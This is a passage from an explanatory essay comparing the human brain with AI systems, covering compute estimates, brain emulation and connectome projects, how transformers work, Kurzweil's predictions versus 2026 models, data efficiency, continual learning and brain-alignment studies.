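Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain's performance would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In his website Q&A, he favoured the lower figure and noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had reached it too. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, which gives 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴. The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per gram as the retina.

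Kurzweil put the brain's memory at 20 billion bytes, which a personal computer could already hold. In 2005 he had estimated about 60 times more, so these numbers are rough.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared several ways of making the estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of them counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike:

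low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second

high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. He based the upper limit partly on the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

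These figures are for doing what the brain does by any efficient method, and copying the brain's own method could take much more computation. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second for a simulation of spiking neurons and 10²² for one that included the electrical behaviour within each cell.

Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI data centres use, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about twice Carlsmith's central estimate and within Kurzweil's range. Kurzweil was too optimistic about price, because he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020. At the B200's reported price of $30,000 to $40,000, $1,000 buys well under a hundredth of that.

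### A brain's lifetime and an AI's training

Computation can also be added up over the whole time a system spends learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performed the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. That is about 500 times as many, but the ratio depends heavily on the estimate for the brain.

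| Operations a second for a brain | Total over 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with the brain's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times less |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is roughly right, a shortage of computing power is no longer a good explanation whenever Grok 4 cannot do something a 30-year-old can learn to do. The difference must come from something else, such as how each learns, what experience each learns from, or what each starts with. This supports Kurzweil's view that hardware would stop being the main obstacle and software would matter more.

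The comparison does not show that the brain's learning method is 500 times better. A brain does not start from nothing, because evolution shaped its genes. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that simulating the evolution of animal nervous systems would take about 10⁴¹ operations, many times more than Grok 4's training used. Grok 4 also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can answer millions of people at once. An operation on a chip has no exact counterpart in the brain, so the 10¹⁵ figure is only an estimate of what a computer would need to match a brain.

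### The large simulation projects

A comment under Myers's second post cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had said that the whole human brain could be simulated within ten years. Markram had started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a detailed simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Where data were missing, the team used general rules to predict which cells would connect. The simulation reproduced several kinds of activity that other researchers had recorded in living tissue, but it did not learn or control an animal. The project closed at the end of 2024 without simulating a human brain.

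Markram also led the proposal for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union supported from 2013 to 2023. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and the project then moved away from trying to simulate a whole human brain. It spent about €600 million and produced a detailed brain atlas and a set of shared computing tools, which neuroscientists find useful.

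These failures count against Markram's timetable more than against Kurzweil's method, which did not rely on bottom-up simulation. But the whole-brain models that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s do not exist either.

### From worm to mouse

Biologists have made better progress with maps of real nervous systems. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. In 2024 researchers in Beijing simulated 136 of its neurons together with its body, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards food as real worms do. The wiring diagram does not include the strengths of the connections, so the researchers first had to adjust these to match recordings of real neurons.

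In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with, which the diagram doesn't show. This is good evidence for Allen and Greaves's claim about the bird, since the worm's anatomy has been available for decades.

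In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Artificial neural networks traced the cells through millions of images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting the mistakes. Kurzweil had expected brain data to improve AI, but this project needed AI to collect the data.

The fly map has already helped researchers understand how some circuits work. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to build a simple spiking model and predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. About 90% of the predictions that could be tested matched experiments. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting circuits using the real wiring, without knowing the connection strengths. They trained the model to detect motion, and many of its neurons came to respond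 as the real ones do. They could do this without measuring the connection strengths because they knew what the circuit was for.

The project closest to Kurzweil's plan is MICrONS, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. A US intelligence research agency launched it in 2016 to find the cortex's algorithms and use them to improve machine learning. The team recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. They then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contained about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The results, published in April 2025, include evidence that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another. Neuroscientists have learned a lot from the data, but it has not yet led to a widely used AI method.

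The largest complete map of an adult animal's brain thus grew from 302 neurons to 139,255 in 38 years, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would be complete around 2107. This estimate is crude, because progress has been much faster recently than in the 1990s. But it illustrates Myers's point about a penny in a bank account, that exponential growth can still take a very long time.

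Storage would also be a problem. Researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, and the images took up 1.4 million billion bytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

The newest reports show that simulations are growing faster than the data needed to make them accurate. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle described a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran roughly 32 times slower than real time. No complete wiring diagram of a mouse's cortex exists, so the team used data on cell types and typical connections between regions to build a model of a typical mouse cortex rather than a copy of a particular one.

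In a 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues identified data as the main bottleneck and estimated that the cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Costs will probably keep falling as AI takes over more of the checking, but the map would still lack the strengths of the synapses and chemical signals like those Randi and colleagues found in the worm. Similarly, the simulated fly of 2026 was missing an electrical junction.

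### Kurzweil's forecast for 2030

In his 2010 letter, Kurzweil said researchers would reverse-engineer the brain well enough to "understand its basic principles of operation within two decades". The NESS criticises this prediction as too vague to be proved wrong, since one could argue that scientists already understood the brain's basic functions in 2010. Given Kurzweil's purpose, a fairer test is whether researchers can explain how the cortex handles something like language or planning clearly enough for engineers to build a machine that does it the same way.

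Sixteen years later, neuroscientists can do this for a few circuits, such as those that detect motion in a fly. They still disagree about whether the human neocortex uses one algorithm or many, and nobody can explain how its neurons store the meaning of a word, so the forecast will probably fail this test.

AI could still speed up neuroscience enough for researchers to understand the brain by 2030. Neural networks have already sped up the tracing of neurons. But if researchers need very capable AI to understand the brain by then, engineers will have to build that AI first, without that understanding.

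## How the leading AI systems compare with the brain and with Kurzweil's design

The strongest general-purpose AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, and as far as outsiders can tell, all of them are some kind of transformer. Their developers publish little about how they work. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which went on general release in October 2026, has 14 pages, and according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the card describes the training only as using the usual data sources and typical methods. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, had to treat the architecture of OpenAI's flagship model as a matter of rumour. More is known about open-weight models, because anyone can download and inspect the trained network.

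### How a transformer processes text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. For attention, each layer multiplies a token's list by three tables of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information that would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues defined the operation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

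Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens by multiplying the matching entries of a query and a key and adding the results. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing as d increases. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by replacing each score s with eˢ and dividing by the total.

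Suppose the text so far is "The glass fell and it", and the model has to predict the next word. To keep the example small, we ignore "the" and "and" and let d be 4. The query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys are (2, 1, 0, 0) for "glass", (1, 0, 0, 1) for "fell" and (0, 1, 0, 2) for "it". The scores are therefore 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

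Now suppose the value of "glass" is (1, 0), where the first number stands for something breakable, and the value of "fell" is (0, 1), where the second number stands for a fall. If the value of "it" is (0, 0), the output is (0.67, 0.24). The list for "it" now includes the information that something breakable has fallen, which later layers can use to give "broke" a high probability. Real lists have thousands of entries, few of them with such a clear meaning, and each layer runs many of these operations in parallel.

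After attention, ordinary units process each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list instead of replacing it. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to pick the next one.

During training, the network makes the same predictions for text that people have already written, so the right answer is always available. The error for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. If it gave "broke" a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.3 would lower the error to 1.20. Training uses backpropagation to adjust every weight, including those that produce the queries, keys and values. The network acquires weights that connect "it" with "glass", without a programmer writing a rule, because such connections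 reduce the error over a huge number of sentences. Developers then train the model further on good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose answers a computer can check.

### The transformer and the cortex

The cortex has far more feedback than a standard transformer. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen compiled the known connections among 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey and found that most pathways ran in both directions. In a transformer, signals pass from the first layer to the last, and the only feedback is that each chosen token becomes part of the next input. A model that reasons at length before answering uses this loop thousands of times, but only one token goes back each time.

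Some models of 2026, called "looped" transformers, repeat part of their calculation internally. Thinking Machines Lab runs the middle layers of Inkling 2 Mini three times for every token, and the Chinese company Z.ai does something similar in GLM-5.4 (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.4*, quoting both developers). This makes the models a little more like the cortex, where the same circuits work on an input repeatedly. It is unclear whether looping makes models much better. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, or weights, matches models with two to three trillion, but its announcement included no benchmark scores for it (Maier 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*).

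A test by a company in Vilnius suggests that repetition alone does little for a finished network. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes running a few layers of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, two or three times without retraining it. Each pass moved the network only part of the way:

x ← x + (1/K)(g(x) − x)

Here x is the network's internal state, g is the group of layers and K is the number of passes. No setting improved accuracy on a broad knowledge test by more than chance would explain, and several reduced it. A network trained with loops from the start might still learn to use them.

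GPT-6 Astra may be such a network. The American publication The Information reported this two days before Astra's release, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would limit the amount of looping but not rule it out.

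The two also seem to learn by different rules. Backpropagation calculates a unit's error from the exact strengths of connections further along the network, and neuroscientists know of no way for a synapse to obtain that information. Synapses change mainly in response to the activity of the two cells they join and to chemical signals such as dopamine. *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), by Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, argues that feedback connections could nudge the activity of neurons in ways that carry similar information. The cortex might then approximate backpropagation, but nobody has shown that it does.

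A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a conversation, so it can retrieve the exact wording of a sentence from hundreds of pages back. GLM-5.4 accepts up to a million tokens, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026), a Japanese report on its launch. People, by contrast, can hold only a few items in mind at once, and they usually remember the gist of a text rather than its words.

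Exact memory is expensive, because each new token requires a comparison with all the earlier ones. Qwen3.8-27B reduces the cost by using a different kind of memory in 48 of its 64 layers, as Digisensus explains. These layers, called Gated DeltaNet, keep a running memory and update it in place. Songlin Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, used an update that can be written as

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

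S is a fixed-size table of numbers, and k and v are the key and value of the latest token. The number α controls how quickly the table's old contents fade. Multiplying the faded table αS by k gives the value the memory currently holds for that key. The update moves this value towards v, and β controls the size of the correction. A limited memory that fades and is corrected in this way is more like a brain's than a perfect transcript is, although its designers mainly wanted to process long texts efficiently.

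The difference in energy use depends on what one counts. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, which would power a 20-watt brain for about 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write a similar reply. The figure leaves out training, and requests that involve long reasoning use much more energy.

Some models save energy by using only part of the network at a time. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion, or 5%, for each token. Energy limits activity in the brain too. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that the cortex has enough energy for only about 1% of its neurons to be highly active at once.

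### What became of Kurzweil's design

Kurzweil's 2012 plan got the broad approach right and most of the methods wrong. The table compares its main parts with common practice in 2026.

| Kurzweil's plan | Leading systems |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical hidden Markov models | Transformers |
| A genetic algorithm to choose the settings | Settings chosen mostly by researchers, using theory and small trial runs |
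| One or two levels learned at a time | All layers learned together by gradient descent |
| A start from networks that can already read | Reading learned from random starting weights |
| Repeated reading of the same documents | Most documents read once or a few times |
| Education from billions of web pages | The same, with books, code and other data |
| Learned skills copied between machines | The same |
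| A module that constantly checks stored ideas for contradictions | No such module; models learn to check their reasoning as they answer |
| Exact databases and algorithms | Search engines and programs that the model can run |

Hidden Markov models lost to neural networks partly because they store information inefficiently. The model is in only one state at a time, so that state has to represent everything relevant about the past. To store n independent yes-or-no facts, the model needs a separate state for every combination, or 2ⁿ states. Thirty facts, such as whether the subject is plural and whether the speaker is joking, would require more than a billion states. A neural network can represent the same facts with 30 numbers. Arranging the states in a hierarchy helps, but each level still has the same problem.

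Learning one layer at a time was a respectable idea, and in 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived interest in deep networks by training them this way. Training all the layers together was difficult because the chain rule multiplies the error signal by a factor at each layer. If each factor is 0.5, the signal after 20 layers is 0.5²⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size.

Engineers solved this with better starting weights, better units and, from 2015, "residual" connections, which add a layer's input h to its result. The output is h + f(h), so the factor is 1 + f′(h), which stays close to 1 when f′(h) is small. Training all the layers together then had a clear advantage, because the lower layers could keep adapting to suit the higher ones. In Kurzweil's design, the lower levels would have stayed fairly stable once they had learned. In 2012, the year his book came out,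 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with an eight-layer network trained all at once.

Gradient descent also gets more information from each attempt than a genetic algorithm does, because one backward pass shows how to improve every weight, whereas a genetic algorithm gets only a score for each candidate. Kurzweil wanted to use evolution only for settings such as the number of levels, but even this would mean training a population of systems, which is unaffordable when one training run costs tens of millions of dollars. Evolution still has a smaller role. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to generate changes to programs and keeps the best versions. It sped up one part of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

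In the author's Q&A for *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil rightly said that programs did not yet match people because their hardware was weak, they could not build their own hierarchies, and they were poorly educated. Progress came from improvements in all three. Neural networks, for example, learn hierarchies. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) showed that a language model's earlier layers were most useful for identifying parts of speech and its later layers for working out which words refer to the same thing. But these levels overlap and, unlike the levels in Kurzweil's design, are not made of separate recognisers with one pattern each.

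He was also right that machines could learn mostly by reading. His idea of rereading has some support too. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that, when text is scarce, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text.

In the magazine extract from his book, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would need a fictional life story to pass the Turing test, and would have to hide much of its knowledge. The model that did best in Jones and Bergen's test had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. Kurzweil also pointed out that Watson could name the themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* only by finding documents that discussed them. Language models can now suggest themes for a manuscript that no critic has read. Kurzweil expected "question-answering systems that really work" within three to five years, but ChatGPT did not appear until ten years later.

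### Kurzweil's work at Google

At Google, Kurzweil led a team that worked on understanding language. One of its products was a new version of Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. Other Google researchers had built the first version, released in 2015, which composed replies word by word.

Matthew Henderson, Kurzweil and colleagues described a cheaper method in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017). One network turns an email x into a list of numbers h(x), and another turns each possible reply y into a list g(y). The system ranks replies mainly by the score

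S(x, y) = h(x) · g(y)

The team trained the system to score the reply a person had sent higher than replies to other emails. The team could calculate the lists for common replies in advance, so the system only had to search for the best match. It produced suggestions as good as the first version's with a small fraction of the computation.

Kurzweil and his colleague Brian Strope presented this work in a 2017 Google blog post using the language of the pattern recognition theory of mind. They called it an example of hierarchical language modelling, with modules that each learn to recognise a sequential pattern. The published networks were more ordinary and contained no hidden Markov models. They combined lists of numbers for words and short phrases, passed the result through a few layers of artificial neurons, and learned by gradient descent.

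The team's *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018) turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The lists for "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" would be close even though the two questions share no words. One version averaged the lists for individual words and passed the result through ordinary layers. The other, a transformer, was more accurate but slower on long texts. Talk to Books, a Google experiment from the same year, used related methods to search more than 100,000 books for sentences that would answer a question well.

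Kurzweil's team therefore used the part of his theory that overlapped with deep learning. In a 2013 interview about his plans for Google, Kurzweil said he would call deep learning "hierarchical learning", and in that broad sense his theory fits all these systems. The features that distinguished his theory, such as fixed recognisers of about 100 neurons, do not appear in the team's published work. Google gave him data, computers and staff, so the absence of these features suggests that they offered no obvious practical advantage, although the team may have tried ideas it never published.

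### What the leading systems can do

The games of ARC-AGI-3 provide some of the best evidence about how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, Astra described each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking events. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

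The gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved, while the other preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Memory clearly improved both models' results, but ordinary software could provide it.

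Newer models have done better than Astra on other tests. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9% on the Vals Index, which covers work such as finance, coding, law and tax. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% and Astra 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*. By the end of the month, a second Gemini 4 model, Carbon, led several rankings, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

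One of those rankings, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, had added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks a day earlier. The scores of Chinese open models immediately fell by tens of per cent. Rankings therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks, and the open models that researchers can inspect may be an imperfect guide to the best closed ones.

These results count against the claim that particular abilities require a brain-like organisation, because these models can write programs and work out the rules of a new game without cortical columns. The evidence is strong against a requirement for spiking cells, columns or the brain's division into parts. It is weak against someone who uses "brain-like" to mean only a large network of simple units with learned connections, because a transformer is such a network.

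The evidence doesn't settle whether general intelligence requires a brain-like organisation, because researchers disagree about whether any current system has general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could score perfectly on abstract, turn-based games and still fail to match a person's learning in a kitchen or over a year in an office. Someone who thinks a brain-like organisation is necessary can reasonably say that current systems still lack some ability that the brain's organisation provides. But that claim is testable only if they name the ability before a machine acquires it.

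Past predictions of this kind have a mixed record. Sublime (2024) argued in *The AI Race* that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. The book gave the example of AlphaStar, a program that beat skilled players at the video game *StarCraft II* but at first could not handle maps it had not trained on. Less than three years later, Astra was doing well at unfamiliar games. Sublime also thought that an AGI would need to remember past problems and solutions to avoid repeating its mistakes. Current systems still do this much worse than people.

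Kriuk (2026), in the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts that larger models cover an impressive range of tasks but objects that their structure never changes. A transformer applied to a problem better suited to a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, remains a transformer. But a brain does not turn into a decision tree either, although a person can draw one on paper, and a language model can write one as a program and run it.

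### How much data they need

The strongest evidence that AI still lacks something the brain has is the amount of text it needs. The organisers of BabyLM, an annual contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimated that children hear between two and seven million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open-weight model from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. That is very roughly 27 trillion words, about 300,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

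Entries to the BabyLM competition are trained on 100 million words of text or fewer. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries were about as good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens. They were transformers with modest changes, so a machine doesn't need a brain-like architecture to learn a good deal of grammar from roughly as many words as a child encounters. But the winners went through the text hundreds of times, and they learned far less about the world than a 12-year-old has.

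Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training their models on easy text before harder text, mostly without success. This is also mild evidence against Kurzweil's plan to teach a machine in stages. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to do better, and none beat the organisers' own models at learning from words and pictures together.

Counting only words may exaggerate the difference. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old's optic nerves have carried around 10¹⁴ bytes, based on about 16,000 waking hours at about two million bytes a second. Qwen3's training text contained a similar amount, at about four bytes a token. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind usually learn to speak fluently, so vision cannot fully explain how children learn language from so few words.

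Evolution may explain some of the difference. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that training a model on text is partly like a person's learning and partly like the evolution that preceded it. If so, it is unfair to compare the training text with one childhood. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel a different view in November 2025. He thought models generalise much worse than people. He pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though these are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He suggested that people have a better way of learning.

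If Sutskever is right, studying the brain could help engineers find the better method, but the brain's method would not necessarily be the only good one. A machine that needs far more data than a person could still reach general intelligence if enough data exists, although it would struggle with skills for which examples are rare.

### Learning after training

A person's synapses change throughout life, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developers release it. Argon's built-in knowledge, for example, ends in March 2026, about seven months before most people could use the model. A model can learn within a conversation, because attention gives it access to earlier text, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless the surrounding software saves it. Changing the weights after every conversation is risky, because networks tend to lose old skills as they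 learn new ones.

At a conference in September 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning among the abilities that current systems lack. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same complaint to Patel a month later, saying that people cannot tell a model something and expect it to remember. He thought fixing this and other weaknesses would take about a decade.

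Amodei was more optimistic in his interview. He thought continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and learning from a long context could be enough for most work. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 25 working days of experience for an employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day. That is enough for many projects, but an engineer or a doctor takes years to become an expert. Software that saves notes can extend the period, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but a model has to reread its notes, while practice changes how a person perceives and acts.

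The case of Henry Molaison, an American who lost most of both hippocampi in a brain operation in 1953, partly supports both sides. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he could hold conversations and scored 112 on an intelligence test, where the average is 100. So a mind can be intelligent in many ways without this kind of learning. But Molaison had learned normally for 27 years before the operation, could still learn some physical skills, and needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A machine with the same limitation could be very useful without being able to do everything a person can.

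An AGI probably has to keep learning in some form, since people do so in almost every job. This requirement concerns what the system does, and engineers might meet it by copying the brain's division between fast and slow memory, by retraining models every night on the day's records, or by a method that no animal uses.

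## Whether trained networks come to resemble the brain unasked

Nobody designed the transformer to work like the cortex, and the two differ in feedback, memory and probably learning rules. Training could still make a network more like a brain. If it did so in every sufficiently capable system, a weak form of the necessity claim would be true. Researchers have looked for signs of this by comparing activity inside trained networks with recordings from brains.

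### How researchers measure brain alignment

Brain alignment is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same input. Researchers give the same pictures or sentences to a model and to people or monkeys. They use part of the data to fit a formula, called a regression, that predicts the brain's responses from the model's activations, then test it on the rest.

Suppose one unit in a model has activations of 1, 2 and 3 for three sentences, and a small patch of a person's brain responds to them with strengths of 2, 7 and 6. The straight line that fits these points best is

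predicted response = 1 + 2 × activation

Four new sentences produce activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the formula predicts responses of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The patch's actual responses are 4, 2, 8 and 6. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because brain recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, often by predicting one person's responses from other people's brain activity. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.75, a model with a correlation of 0.6 has a normalised score of 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. Some researchers square both correlations first and report the share of explainable variance, so they would report the same result as 0.36 ÷ 0.5625 = 0.64.

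Real studies use many activations at once, which makes it easy to fit the noise in the data by accident. A common precaution is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of the model's activations for item i, yᵢ is the brain's response, and λ sets the penalty for large weights.

### The early results

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared artificial networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps monkeys recognise objects. They recorded from 168 sites while monkeys looked at 5,760 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They searched for layered networks that recognised objects well, without using any brain data in the search. The top layer of their best network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferotemporal cortex, far more than earlier models had. Networks that recognised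 objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. Linsley, Feng and Serre point out in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models against three sets of brain recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in two of the sets, though much less in the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44.

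The "nearly 100%" figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the noise ceiling in the larger of those two sets was a correlation of only about 0.32. A model that reached that ceiling accounted for about 10% of the variation in the recorded signal. The rest might be noise or brain activity that differs from one person to the next.

### Better models stopped matching the brain better

Recent studies of vision contradict the expectation, based on early results, that networks would keep getting more brain-like as they improved. Linsley and colleagues examined scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of brain alignment. Alignment with the inferotemporal cortex rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, at which point they explained about half of the neural variance. More accurate networks were less aligned. The team found the same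 reversal when they compared hundreds of networks with a second set of recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognised objects better than people did, matched monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019, did.

One explanation is that the best networks recognise objects in ways that primates do not. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them identify the object, and compared these with the parts that influenced the networks most. The match got worse once networks passed a certain accuracy, because they relied more on clues such as background textures. But when the researchers trained networks to use the features people had marked, alignment with the neurons improved. Accuracy alone therefore does not make a network resemble a primate's visual system, although extra training can bring an accurate network closer to it.

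Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary size and training data separately. They found that alignment levelled off rather than fell. Their formulas for the neural score and for a behavioural score, which measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do, were

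neural score = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

where C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations. Raising the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations would increase the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.46, but the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60. The second figure assumes that the trend continues at larger scales. If it does, networks will make increasingly human-like decisions without their internal activity becoming much more like a brain's.

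The two teams studied different networks, which may explain why they disagree about whether alignment falls. Linsley and colleagues used existing models, some trained on enormous collections of internet images, while Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own on smaller collections under controlled conditions. Neither team found the continued rise in alignment that one would expect if more capable networks were always more brain-like.

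Language models' alignment with the brain also levels off during training. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using copies of each saved at 34 points during training. They compared the models with the brain's language network, a group of regions that respond much more to language than to arithmetic or music. Alignment barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then stayed roughly level for the rest of the 300 billion. Larger models were not reliably better aligned once the researchers compared the same number of units from each.

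Alignment rose as the models learned grammar, but their knowledge of the world and their reasoning kept improving long after it had stopped rising. This makes sense if the language network deals mainly with the form of language, as the evidence from brain damage suggests: people with damage confined to that network can often still reason and do mathematics. Better models might therefore be growing more like other parts of the brain, which AlKhamissi and colleagues said researchers should test.

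### High scores for the wrong reasons

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that predicting brain responses well does not show that a network sees as people do. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape, texture and background go together, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Only an experiment that separates these features can reveal the difference. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture using pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22% of the time.

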